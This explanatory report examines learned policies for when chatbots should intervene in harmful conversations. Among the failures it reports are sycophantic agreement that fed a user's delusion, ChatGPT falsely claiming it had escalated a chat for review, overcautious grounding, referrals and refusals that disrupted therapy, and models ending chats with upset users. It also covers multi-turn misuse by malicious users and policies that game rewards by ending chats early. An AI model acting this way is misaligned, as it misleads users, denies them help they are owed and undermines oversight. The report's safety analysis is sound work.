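# Learned policies for when an AI system should intervene in harmful conversations

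## What an intervention policy is and why one might be learned

An intervention policy is a rule that decides, at each turn of a conversation between a person and an AI system, what the system should do. Usually it should just answer. Sometimes it is better to intervene, which means doing something other than simply answering in order to reduce harm, such as asking a question, changing direction, warning the person, referring them to help or ending the exchange. The rule can be part of the assistant itself or of a monitor, a separate model that reads the conversation and instructs the assistant how to respond. People can write the rule by hand or have a program find it through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a high score. The main question about learning a policy this way is whether it helps the person in the conversation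 or only raises the score that stands in for helping.

### Two kinds of harmful conversation

An at-risk user may come to harm, for example through suicidal thoughts, delusion or dependence on the chatbot, while a malicious user wants help harming somebody else. Companies already treat the two differently. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT should respond to a user in distress by calming the situation and pointing to local crisis services. A user who seems to be planning violence faces human review, a ban and, if the danger to others is imminent and credible, a report to the police.

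In an invented example of an at-risk conversation, a woman who lost her job in the spring asks a chatbot how to sleep better. She then asks how to get out of a phone contract early and what to tell an animal shelter about an elderly dog. A few messages later, she asks for help with a letter to her sister that won't leave the sister feeling guilty. Every request is ordinary, and together they fit a move abroad about as well as they fit a plan to die. A crisis number after the question about the dog would baffle her if she were emigrating, but cheerful help with the letter could be a terrible mistake if she were suicidal. Asking her plainly what is going on would probably show which it is, provided the earlier replies gave her some reason to answer honestly.

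The next example, also invented, is malicious. A man asks how running clubs welcome newcomers. He then asks for a friendly introduction in the voice of a thirty-year-old woman who has just moved to town. Finally, he pastes in some posts by a club member and asks which mornings she seems to be free for a run. The first message is innocent, and the second could come from a novelist. The third could come from a shy man looking for a running partner, but it is suspicious after the request for a false persona, and by then the assistant has already written the introduction.

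The same action has a different value in the two cases. A question gives the woman a chance to say more, but the man can lie in reply. A refusal may stop him, but it may also leave her alone with her plan. The policy has to select an action when it is unclear which sort of person is typing, and some people are both. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizoaffective disorder who told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. The first replies appeared to encourage him. The safety filters later activated and urged him to seek help, but police shot him dead the same day.

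In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) measured how much a message-by-message view can miss when users are malicious. They built a set of harmful projects and gave each to a chatbot both as a single message stating the whole aim and as a conversation in which a language model played the user and worked through the project step by step. The harm score rose from 9.85% in single messages to 86.36% in conversations for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3-4B, and from 0% to 14.39% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Some of that gap comes from the selection of projects, because the study included only those that break naturally into at least three stages. Even so, a test that sent GPT-5-mini only single messages would have found no harm.

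### Scores and thresholds

Systems usually intervene according to a rule fixed in advance. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories or scores it, rates each message for risk. When the score crosses a threshold, the system gives a set response, such as a refusal or a crisis number. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) states the rule formally. If pₜ is the risk score at turn t and τ (tau) is the threshold, the system raises an alert at the first turn where pₜ > τ. The designer still has to decide how much of the conversation to give the classifier, what value to set for τ and what an alert should trigger.

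*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a working example, built to make users aware of risks as they chat. Its classifier is a language model that receives earlier turns as context but is instructed to flag only problems in the current exchange. That makes sense for a warning about the text on the screen. In the woman's conversation, the classifier would have the dog and the phone contract as context when the letter came up, but it might still flag nothing, because nothing is wrong with any one exchange.

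*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this failure conversational risk accumulation, where each message passes the filter but the session as a whole gradually becomes unsafe. Lowering τ catches more of these sessions but causes more over-intervention, where the system intervenes in conversations that don't call for it, such as those of novelists and emigrants.

There is also some evidence that warning signs cluster. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) analyzed 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and found that a risk factor detected in one reply tended to recur in the next and to appear alongside others. One detection is weak evidence that anybody is being harmed, and a rule that considers each message in isolation cannot use the stronger evidence that a run of detections provides.

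A conversation with an at-risk user may contain no forbidden text for a filter to find. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2026), Monperrus and Stenqvist gave the example of a chatbot that tells a paranoid person it understands why they feel everyone is against them. No keyword filter would stop that sentence, and in most conversations nobody would want it to. The harm can also lie in something the system never wrote. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) found that their system's remaining failures included not asking the question that would have uncovered a hidden crisis. A filter on outputs cannot catch a missing question. Clinicians have begun to call for assessing chatbot safety over whole conversations as they unfold, which Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues describe in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*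 as a move from end points to trajectories.

Much of this can be fixed without learning. A fixed rule can keep a running total, and *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes three signals computed over the whole session. But better detection doesn't settle how to respond. The effect of a response may show only several turns later, and the best moment for it depends on what the two sides have already said. Schmidgall and colleagues built this dependence into their tests by having psychiatrists play patients who held back the critical facts until the system had established rapport and asked about the right things. The same question could fail early in such an interview and succeed later. A rule that ties one response to one score cannot represent that difference.

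### The Allan Brooks transcripts

Over about three weeks of talking to ChatGPT in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a new form of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The exchange ran to more than a million words and, by Nolan's account, 300 hours. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. His analysis, published that October as *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the messages ChatGPT had sent.

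The tools were classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed to study emotional wellbeing and released publicly in March 2025. Adler ran some of them on parts of the transcripts. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness.

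Those percentages need careful interpretation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which introduced a set of 25 such classifiers, presents their output as descriptive statistics about patterns of use and warns that they may misclassify particular conversations. Zeff's article also gives no comparable figures for ordinary chats. Brooks was talking to GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew one update to that model because it was "overly flattering or agreeable", as the company put it in a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Some of the agreement Brooks received may have been common to all users, but the signal in his case still does not seem faint.

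Adler applied the classifiers afterwards, and Zeff writes that it is "unclear" whether OpenAI was running any of them on Brooks's messages at the time. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, adds that OpenAI has not said that it uses them. Adler described the signal to Nolan as "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". That may be right, but it assumes that the classifiers were running at the time, which the public record does not establish. None of these accounts reports an automatic intervention during the three weeks.

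When Brooks saw through the delusion and asked ChatGPT to report itself, it said it was escalating the conversation and later said the session had been marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI told Nolan that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT handles distress, partly by encouraging breaks in long sessions.

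If the classifiers had been running live and had triggered a fixed response, that response would have appeared on most of ChatGPT's messages for three weeks, and Brooks would presumably have learned to scroll past it. ChatGPT might have succeeded by questioning the mathematics on the first day, suggesting that he show it to a mathematician, or urging him to start a new chat, which Adler recommends. (Brooks in fact got free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.) Choosing among these options requires knowing what each would lead to, and a risk score doesn't provide that information.

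### How reinforcement learning poses the problem

Reinforcement learning trains a **policy** using the consequences of its actions. The policy maps states to actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. The **state** is the situation in which the policy must choose an action. In a conversation, this is everything said so far, or as much of it as the policy receives as input. The **action** is what the policy does next, and the **reward** is a number that training tries to maximise. A **trajectory** is one whole conversation, represented as a sequence of states and actions.

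Guo and colleagues trained a monitor whose state consists of the user's messages, the assistant's replies and the monitor's earlier advice. Its action is to give the assistant new advice or none. The state does not include the user's real aim. During training, the reward depends partly on whether the simulated user is malicious, but the monitor has to infer this from the conversation, as it would with a real person.

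Rewards can arrive late, so the designer must decide how much a late one counts. **Discounting** multiplies a reward k turns ahead by γᵏ, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and the policy tries to maximize the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Suppose a soothing reply to the woman with the letter earns 0.5 at once, while an awkward question earns nothing now and 1 four turns later, when she explains what is wrong. With γ at 0.9, the question is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the policy should ask it. With γ at 0.8, the question is worth only about 0.41, so the policy should give the soothing reply. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, again as Georgetown Law quotes it, was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This resembles the error of setting γ too low, though the explanation does not mention discount factors.

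Guo and colleagues score the finished conversation as a whole, so advice given at the start can get credit for a benefit that appears at the end. The score does not include what happens to the user after the conversation.

Guo and colleagues and Schmidgall and colleagues both train their models with versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives a reward. For example, four conversations with the same simulated user might receive 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.5. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts that average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, here about 0.32, giving "advantages" of roughly +1.3, +0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. Training then makes what the model wrote in the first two attempts more probable and what it wrote in the last two less probable. A safeguard called clipping limits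 how much a single update can gain by shifting those probabilities, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy. Because each attempt is compared with the group's average, the model learns nothing from four equally good conversations, and the least bad of four poor ones is still reinforced.

Guo and colleagues also branch the conversation. At a given turn, the monitor produces several alternative pieces of advice, and the simulation continues the conversation from that point with each one. This lets them compare how the conversations turn out, which nobody could do for Brooks because that conversation happened only once. The comparison depends on the simulated user reacting as a real one would.

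### What fixed rules do well

A fixed rule gives the same response to the same score, so an auditor can replay a message and check the result. A company can also explain the rule to a regulator in a sentence.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it promised that a linked parent could get an alert if a teenager's conversation turned dangerous. The promise has the form of a fixed rule, so outsiders could test it. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after the launch. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that testers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts, in sessions of up to an hour, without triggering a parental alert. Wider testing triggered four alerts, all on accounts with longer histories. ChatGPT also failed to make more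 than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers judged warranted.

OpenAI disputes the findings. It says that alerts begin only three hours after a parent links an account, and Common Sense replies that some of its test accounts fell inside that window but not all. The quarrel is at least about something that logs could settle. The law is moving towards duties of the same checkable kind. California's Adam's Law, in force from July 2027, covers crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), the product failed tests tied to all three. (Common Sense Media sponsored the law, and OpenAI endorsed it.)

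A learned policy would be harder to check in this way. If it asked another question at the fifth turn, where a rule would have given a crisis number, that could be a dangerous mistake or a better decision, and counting referrals would not show which. When a teenager states a suicidal intention outright, learning seems to add little to a rule that always makes a referral. The case for learning rests on conversations like the one about the letter, which no rule written in advance is likely to cover. To train a policy for those conversations, somebody first has to choose a number to represent how well the woman is doing, and training will adjust the policy to raise that number even if she is no better off.

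## Choosing what the system may do, from asking a question to ending the conversation

A policy can use only the actions its designers give it. If the list has nothing between answering and showing a crisis number, the policy can never learn to ask the plain question that the woman with the letter seemed to need. But a long list makes training slower and riskier, because the policy has to try each action many times to learn when it works, and several actions do harm at the wrong moment.

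Guo and colleagues group their monitor's advice into five families. The list below is longer and runs roughly from the least to the most forceful action. It gives an invented example of each action for the two conversations described earlier.

| Action | The woman who wants a letter to her sister | The man who asks when the club member runs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Write the letter | List the mornings her posts mention |
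| Ask | Ask whether she is thinking of suicide | Ask whether the runner knows who he is |
| Shape the answer | Write a letter that invites the sister to call | Explain how to join a group run and leave out her timetable |
| Redirect | Put the letter aside and talk about the months since she lost her job | Turn to finding a running partner under his own name |
| Warn | Tell her that her messages together sound worrying | Tell him that following someone under a false name may be stalking |
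| Refer | Give a crisis number or suggest a friend to call | Pass the conversation to human reviewers |
| Refuse | Decline to write the letter | Decline to work out the timetable |
| End | Close the chat | Close the chat |

The system's possible actions can be ranked only loosely by severity, because the same kind of action can be mild or drastic. Involving other people, for example, could mean giving a user a crisis number, which they are free to ignore, or passing the conversation to reviewers, which may lead to a ban or a police report regardless of what the user wants.

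### Carrying on and asking

Carrying on the conversation is usually right, but it becomes harmful when a chatbot's ordinary supportiveness reinforces the person's mental health problem. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having a language model play users. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and mania, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or help with a risky plan. The simulated users held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and a second model scored each chatbot reply for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10.

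Scores rose as the conversations went on, fastest with simulated mania and psychosis. Scores were lower for simulated users with the same aims but no psychiatric vulnerability. Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute much of the problem to replies that would be kind in most conversations, such as agreement and reassurance. The simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, so the scores are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in real conversations.

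Asking a question is the least disruptive way to find out whether it is safe to carry on, but the woman may find it intrusive and leave, and a question about the wrong thing can make matters worse. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who, after two nights without sleep, says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might take this as playful and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. Asking what invincibility feels like would be that kind of exploring, whereas asking whether the user is about to drive would check for danger.

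At least one large randomised trial outside the laboratory has tested chatbots that question people, though it concerned abusive posting rather than suicide or stalking. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities. When a community had removed a comment and a classifier also rated it toxic, the researchers invited the commenter to talk to a chatbot about their online behaviour. About 12%, or 893 people, agreed. The researchers randomly assigned them either to hear from a chatbot or to join a control group that got no conversation. They then compared each person's comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after it.

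In the first wave, the chatbot raised the removed comment and asked why the user had written it. Depending on the group, it then explained the problem, told a story or appealed to the community's rules. Many users became defensive, and some found the bots condescending. For the second wave, the researchers gave the bot a more casual tone and a broader opening question, either about what makes an online conversation productive or about something the user had done online and wasn't proud of. The share of hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which users reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. Some of the improvement may come from differences in who took part, since the blunt invitation drew about 20% of the people who received it and the softer one only about 9%.

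Foote and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from the control group in later toxicity, removals, suspensions or posting volume. People who had reflective conversations didn't change measurably more than people who had hostile ones.

This doesn't prove that the conversations had no effect. Most people who post toxic comments do so rarely, which leaves little room for visible improvement, and the median conversation had only three messages from each side. The bots also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. But the trial matters for training an intervention policy, because a reward based on the transcripts would have strongly favoured the second wave's bots for the remorse people expressed, even though that remorse had no detectable effect on anyone's later comments.

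### Shaping the answer

The system can also change what an answer contains. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which are partial or high-level answers that leave out unsafe detail. This does little harm when the suspicion is unfounded, because the user still gets something. But people can't object to an omission they haven't noticed. A novelist may just conclude that the chatbot is vague, while the man with the running club will probably notice the missing timetable and ask for it in pieces.

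Weilnhammer and colleagues tested how a single better answer affects the rest of a conversation. They split each simulated conversation at the first chatbot reply that scored 7 or more for concern. One branch kept that reply and the other replaced it with a calmer rewrite, and the simulation then continued both with the same chatbot. Across 482 branched conversations, the chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the rewrite. The difference lasted through all five turns the researchers followed, with a coefficient of −0.41 for the rewritten branch and no significant sign of fading.

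If that coefficient is in points on the ten-point scale, as seems likely, the effect is small. Some of it may also come from the scoring method. The judge model read the whole preceding conversation before scoring each later reply, so in the original branch it had just read an alarming message, which could have affected its scores. Its turn-by-turn scores correlated with those of clinicians at 0.49, higher than the clinicians' correlation with each other, which was 0.41.

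The larger gap is that no real people took part. The experiment measured how the chatbot behaved towards a simulated user after the rewrite, not whether anybody would have felt or done better. A companion experiment suggests why the user's side matters. When the researchers rewrote the user's last message instead of the chatbot's, the chatbot's next reply improved much more clearly (a t statistic of −38.3, against −9.3). A policy cannot rewrite what people type, so it can only choose replies that make a calmer answer more likely. A simulated user may not respond to those replies as a real person would.

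Weilnhammer and colleagues propose using the rewrite as a safety feature, in which a classifier detects early escalation and the system edits the reply before the user sees it. They also note that improving one behaviour can worsen another. For example, a warmer reply may avoid one harm but encourage emotional dependence.

Companies have also mostly published evidence about replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* claims a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of the company's desired behaviour, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. This figure doesn't measure whether users fared better.

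### Redirecting and warning

Redirecting changes the course of the conversation. For the sleepless driver, OpenAI said it was working on an update that would have ChatGPT bring the user back to reality by explaining that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommending rest before anything else. Therapists call this grounding, and it seems right for somebody who is about to drive.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same action can ruin a treatment. Its main case is prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress in which the patient recounts a traumatic memory and stays with it long enough to learn that the distress is survivable. A therapist who interrupts to comfort the patient strengthens the habit of avoidance that the therapy is meant to undo.

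The researchers gave four language models 250 moments from a dataset of such sessions and had three other models judge the replies. In one scene, a client relives a car crash, frozen in the path of oncoming traffic. The reference reply, which follows the protocol, only asks for a distress rating. Qwen 3.5 told the client that they were safe in the room and began a breathing exercise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and also suggested calling emergency services or a crisis line if the client couldn't cope. The judges flagged premature grounding 474 times across Qwen, Gemini and GPT-OSS-20B.

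Gemini also treated memories as current emergencies in 49 cases. For example, it advised a client who was recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene. GPT-5.4, which sorted the scenes by severity for the study, had also classified that scene as an imminent risk.

The experiment does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. Suhas and colleagues compared four finished models, but showing that safety training caused the failures would require comparing the same model with and without that training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better than the other three, which the researchers attribute to training that made it better at recognizing when a crisis is real. No patients received the replies, and the judges agreed only weakly about which ones were therapeutically appropriate (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). Their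 agreement about false reassurance was no better than chance.

The clinical argument doesn't depend on those scores, though. Whether to redirect someone depends on what they are doing at the time. Grounding suits the driver but is a mistake with the exposure patient, even though both could write text that triggers the same classifier.

A warning is milder in one respect, because it names a risk and leaves the decision to the user. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, but OpenAI's post gives no figure for how many people take one. Users stop noticing a warning that appears too often, as Allan Brooks presumably would have. A warning can also help the man with the running club avoid detection. Once he learns that the false persona gave him away, he can open a new chat and leave it out.

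### Referring the user to somebody else

A crisis line can stay on the phone with someone or send help, which a chatbot can't. ChatGPT directs users who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory elsewhere. But a misplaced referral may do harm. Suhas and colleagues counted 274 flagged cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services during a controlled therapeutic exercise. Gemini accounted for 139 of them and Claude Sonnet for 2. According to one judge model's output, this confuses clinical support with emergency response and may undermine the patient's trust.

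The policy also has to handle the turns after a well-placed referral, including the likely one in which the person says they won't call. OpenAI admitted in the same August 2025 post that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates aimed at the wider problem of recognising risk that emerges over time.

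The referral can also go to someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then assess the case. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short notice that self-harm came up, without details of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

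Sending a notice by mistake would do more harm than showing a hotline number by mistake, because it gives a friend or parent a false belief about the user that the user can't easily undo. A notice that arrives an hour late may be useless. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. This is a reason to expect the feature to help, but the launch announcement has no results from people who used it.

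### Refusing and ending

A refusal withholds one thing and leaves the conversation open. The man can still read the runner's posts himself. An at-risk user may feel cut off just as they say something difficult. Suhas and colleagues report that some models refused to challenge a patient's distorted thoughts when those thoughts mentioned self-harm. They also tested exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a person examines a distorted thought and works out a more balanced one. When the researchers made the thoughts more severe, one model's task completeness fell from 92% to 71%.

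Ending the conversation goes further, since the user can't then ask for something else. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models this ability in its consumer chat products. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) gives the model's possible welfare as the main reason. Anthropic reported that in tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and "a pattern of apparent distress" when users sought harmful content. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status and saw the feature as a precaution with little downside in case it does.

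Claude's instructions allow it to end a chat only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts at redirection have failed. It must not end the chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, presumably because continuing to talk might dissuade them.

Ending the conversation is a weak defence against malicious users, and Anthropic didn't build the feature mainly for that. It would spare the model one conversation. But the user can start a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message and carry on from there, so it would delay the man with the running club by only a few seconds.

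In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) studied how often models leave conversations when they can. They replayed real conversations from two public collections and let open models leave by using a tool, writing a set phrase or answering a direct question about whether to leave. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. After adjusting for false alarms and for the effect of placing a model in another model's transcript, the researchers lowered their estimate to between 0.06% and 7%.

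For an intervention policy, the reasons for leaving are more worrying than the rates. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, left some conversations because they were emotionally intense, including ones about mental health and even writer's block. Its stated reason was difficulty handling such an emotional topic. An at-risk user could therefore have a chat ended because they were upset. The model also left when a user had correctly pointed out its mistake.

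Ensign and colleagues found that a model's tendency to leave a conversation can vary separately from its tendency to refuse, so designers can't simply tune the two together. In up to 13% of replayed conversations, a model left without refusing. Prompts designed to break down refusals made them rarer but tended to make leaving more common. The ability to end a chat therefore needs its own limits. It should also be tightly restricted during training, because a policy can avoid later penalties by ending the conversation early.

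Microsoft's Bing Chat could end a conversation when a classifier fired or the exchange became tense, and users complained that it did so too often. Ensign and colleagues think Microsoft mainly wanted to avoid controversial output. They also describe milder designs. Auren, a chatbot for personal growth, can block a user temporarily, with longer blocks for repeated or serious abuse. A model could also stay silent until the user calms down or changes the subject.

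The effect of an ending on users is clearest when they were strongly attached to the system. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions. In a random sample of 500 posts, 10% discussed the loss or disruption of a companion. They cite earlier research on Replika, a companion app whose users called their companions "lobotomized" after the company removed erotic roleplay in 2023. Users of Soulmate, another companion app, organised digital funerals when it shut down. When Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, some users described it as "absolute hell", although Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary.

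They found more closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. People who thought the change could be reversed got stuck in cycles of trying to fix it. Both findings come from people who chose to post about their loss, and those who walked away may have been more ready to leave. Losing a companion is also a far bigger event than having one chat closed. Still, the research gives a reason to be cautious about abrupt endings with dependent users. It also raises the possibility that, if users can undo an ending by editing a message, a lonely person will spend the evening trying different versions until one works.

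### What the law already requires

State law now dictates some of these choices for companion chatbots in New York and California. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*.

New York law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm in what users write and to refer those users to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The law requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). It excludes customer service tools and systems used primarily for research or technical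 assistance (Nelson Mullins, *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*).

California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*) also requires a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and requires the operator to publish its protocol. If the operator knows the user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Adam's Law will add to these duties in July 2027.

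In the table's terms, these are duties to warn and to refer. The warnings follow a schedule, whatever is happening in the conversation. The referral depends on detecting suicidal ideation that the user expresses. SB 243 calls for "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and ZwillGen, a law firm, takes this to mean that simple keyword filtering won't be enough. The woman with the letter hasn't expressed suicidal ideation, so the duty to refer may never apply to her.

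From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. A rising count could mean that more people were in danger, that detection had improved, or that the chatbot had started giving crisis numbers to people who didn't need them, such as crime writers. The count would therefore make a bad training target, though it can show a regulator whether an operator refers anybody at all.

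### What to leave to learning

Designers can fix such duties by rule so that training can't change them. In reinforcement learning, the available actions can depend on the state. A fixed rule determines the set A(s) of actions the policy may choose from in state s. If the user has stated an intention to commit suicide, the rule can remove ending the chat from A(s) and attach a crisis referral to whatever action the policy picks. The policy still chooses whether to ask a question, reshape the answer or redirect the conversation, and it still has to word the reply so that the referral doesn't sound like a dismissal.

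Excluding an action from A(s) is stricter than penalising it. A penalty only lowers the score for ending the chat, so a policy will still end it if the expected gain is larger than the penalty. An action outside A(s) has a probability of zero however the training turns out. But this guarantee depends on the detector recognising the state, so the rule has no effect if the detector misses the stated intention.

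Asking, shaping and redirecting are the best candidates for learning, because their timing depends heavily on the person's situation, as the driver and the exposure patient show, and the system can usually recover from a clumsy question at the next turn. A fixed rule can handle referrals after a stated suicidal intention, and the policy can learn when to suggest help in less clear conversations. Notifying a relative or the police is poorly suited to learning by trial and error, because such cases are rare, a mistake can't be undone and the consequences mostly happen where the system can't see them. At OpenAI, trained reviewers assess a case before either is contacted. Ending the chat also seems better kept under tight fixed limits, given how readily Qwen left upset users.

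### Paternalism and the user's right to overrule

One objection applies to every row of the list after the first. Adults are entitled to write sad letters, talk about death and make bad decisions without explaining themselves to a software company. When a chatbot asks, redirects or refers, it replaces the person's own judgement with a guess about what is good for them. The guess is based on a few messages, and the company behind the chatbot has its own reasons for caution, including lawsuits. Some of the Reddit users in Foote and colleagues' trial made a similar complaint. They resented a bot telling them how to behave, and one suspected that its real purpose was to control people's thoughts by controlling their speech.

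The best reply is to let the user see the reason for an intervention and overrule it. The chatbot could tell the woman that the dog, the phone contract and the letter together suggested she might be planning to kill herself, and that it will continue with the letter if that is wrong. If she is moving abroad, saying so takes her half a minute. Stating the reason gives her something specific to correct, and the override leaves the decision with her. Silently shaping the answer does neither, which is a drawback even when it works.

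Trusted Contact follows the same idea, but the user consents in advance. An adult sets it up while well, chooses the contact, is notified before any message is sent, and can remove the contact at any time. Allowing removal is a real concession to autonomy, because the user can presumably do it even in a crisis.

An override is hard to defend when somebody else would bear the harm. The man with the running club can't consent on the runner's behalf, and if he could restore the assistant's help by claiming to be writing a novel, the safeguard would stop only people who hadn't thought to say that. Giving him the full reason is also unwise because he would learn what to hide. OpenAI made a similar distinction in August 2025 by not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, while allowing referrals for threats to others.

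It is also hard to defend when the danger comes from the same judgement the user would rely on to overrule the system. Brooks would probably have dismissed every warning for most of three weeks, because the belief they warned about was also his reason for thinking them mistaken. The sleepless driver is an even stronger case, because other people are on the road. Children are a third exception, which the California law partly covers by requiring reminders for minors that adults don't get.

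An adult who may be suicidal should be able to decline the crisis number and keep talking, since repeating the number until she leaves does not protect her. The system's refusal to provide a method of suicide should hold even if she insists that she is fine.

The letter falls between these. An emigrant and a woman planning her death can both reply that they are moving to Lisbon, so how much that reply should affect the policy's choice depends on what other information the policy has.

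## What the policy can see and which conversations it learns from

The policy receives the woman's reply about Lisbon, and everything else about her, only as text. It has to infer a person's intent, condition and circumstances from what they type.

Designers of voice systems faced a version of this problem well before chatbots. Speech recognisers misheard people, and Williams (2010) described the result as planning under uncertainty, in which a system must act although the state of the conversation is never certain. Such problems are usually modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has an observed state, a hidden state and a belief. The **observed state** is what the policy receives, here the conversation so far. The **hidden state** is the information the policy lacks but needs to choose well, such as whether the woman is planning to die. The **belief** gives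 each possible hidden state a probability, based on the policy's observations.

The belief changes with every turn. If b(s) is the old probability of hidden state s, a is the system's last action and o is the user's new message, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. The sum allows for change, since somebody who was safe yesterday may not be safe today, and the system's own action may be the reason. The factor in front of it favours the states in which that message was likely.

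*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) applies this model to chatbots. The user has a hidden intent that can shift at each turn, and the chatbot receives only the latest message and the history. Scoring is easy in that benchmark because the intent determines a correct answer, but there is no known correct answer for the woman with the letter.

*POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) acknowledges that calculating the belief exactly is infeasible for realistic conversations. A language model that reads the conversation usually chooses an action directly from the text, without calculating a belief. In principle this loses nothing if the model reads the whole history, because the belief depends only on the history. But nobody can then check what probability a decision was based on.

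Human readers can't fully recover a user's hidden state from a conversation either. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians read conversations in which a language model played users with a preset level of suicide risk. Their ratings matched the preset level in 71.6% of 208 cases, and 53 of the 59 mismatched ratings were too low. Some mismatches may have occurred because the model didn't express the risk level it was given.

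Clinicians seem more willing than language models to leave a question open. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a small study of 16 interviews with simulated patients, clinicians left 50% of the assessment fields unclear or unaddressed, while a language model left 22%. A policy built on such a model may act on a firmer conclusion than the text supports.

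### How weak signals add up

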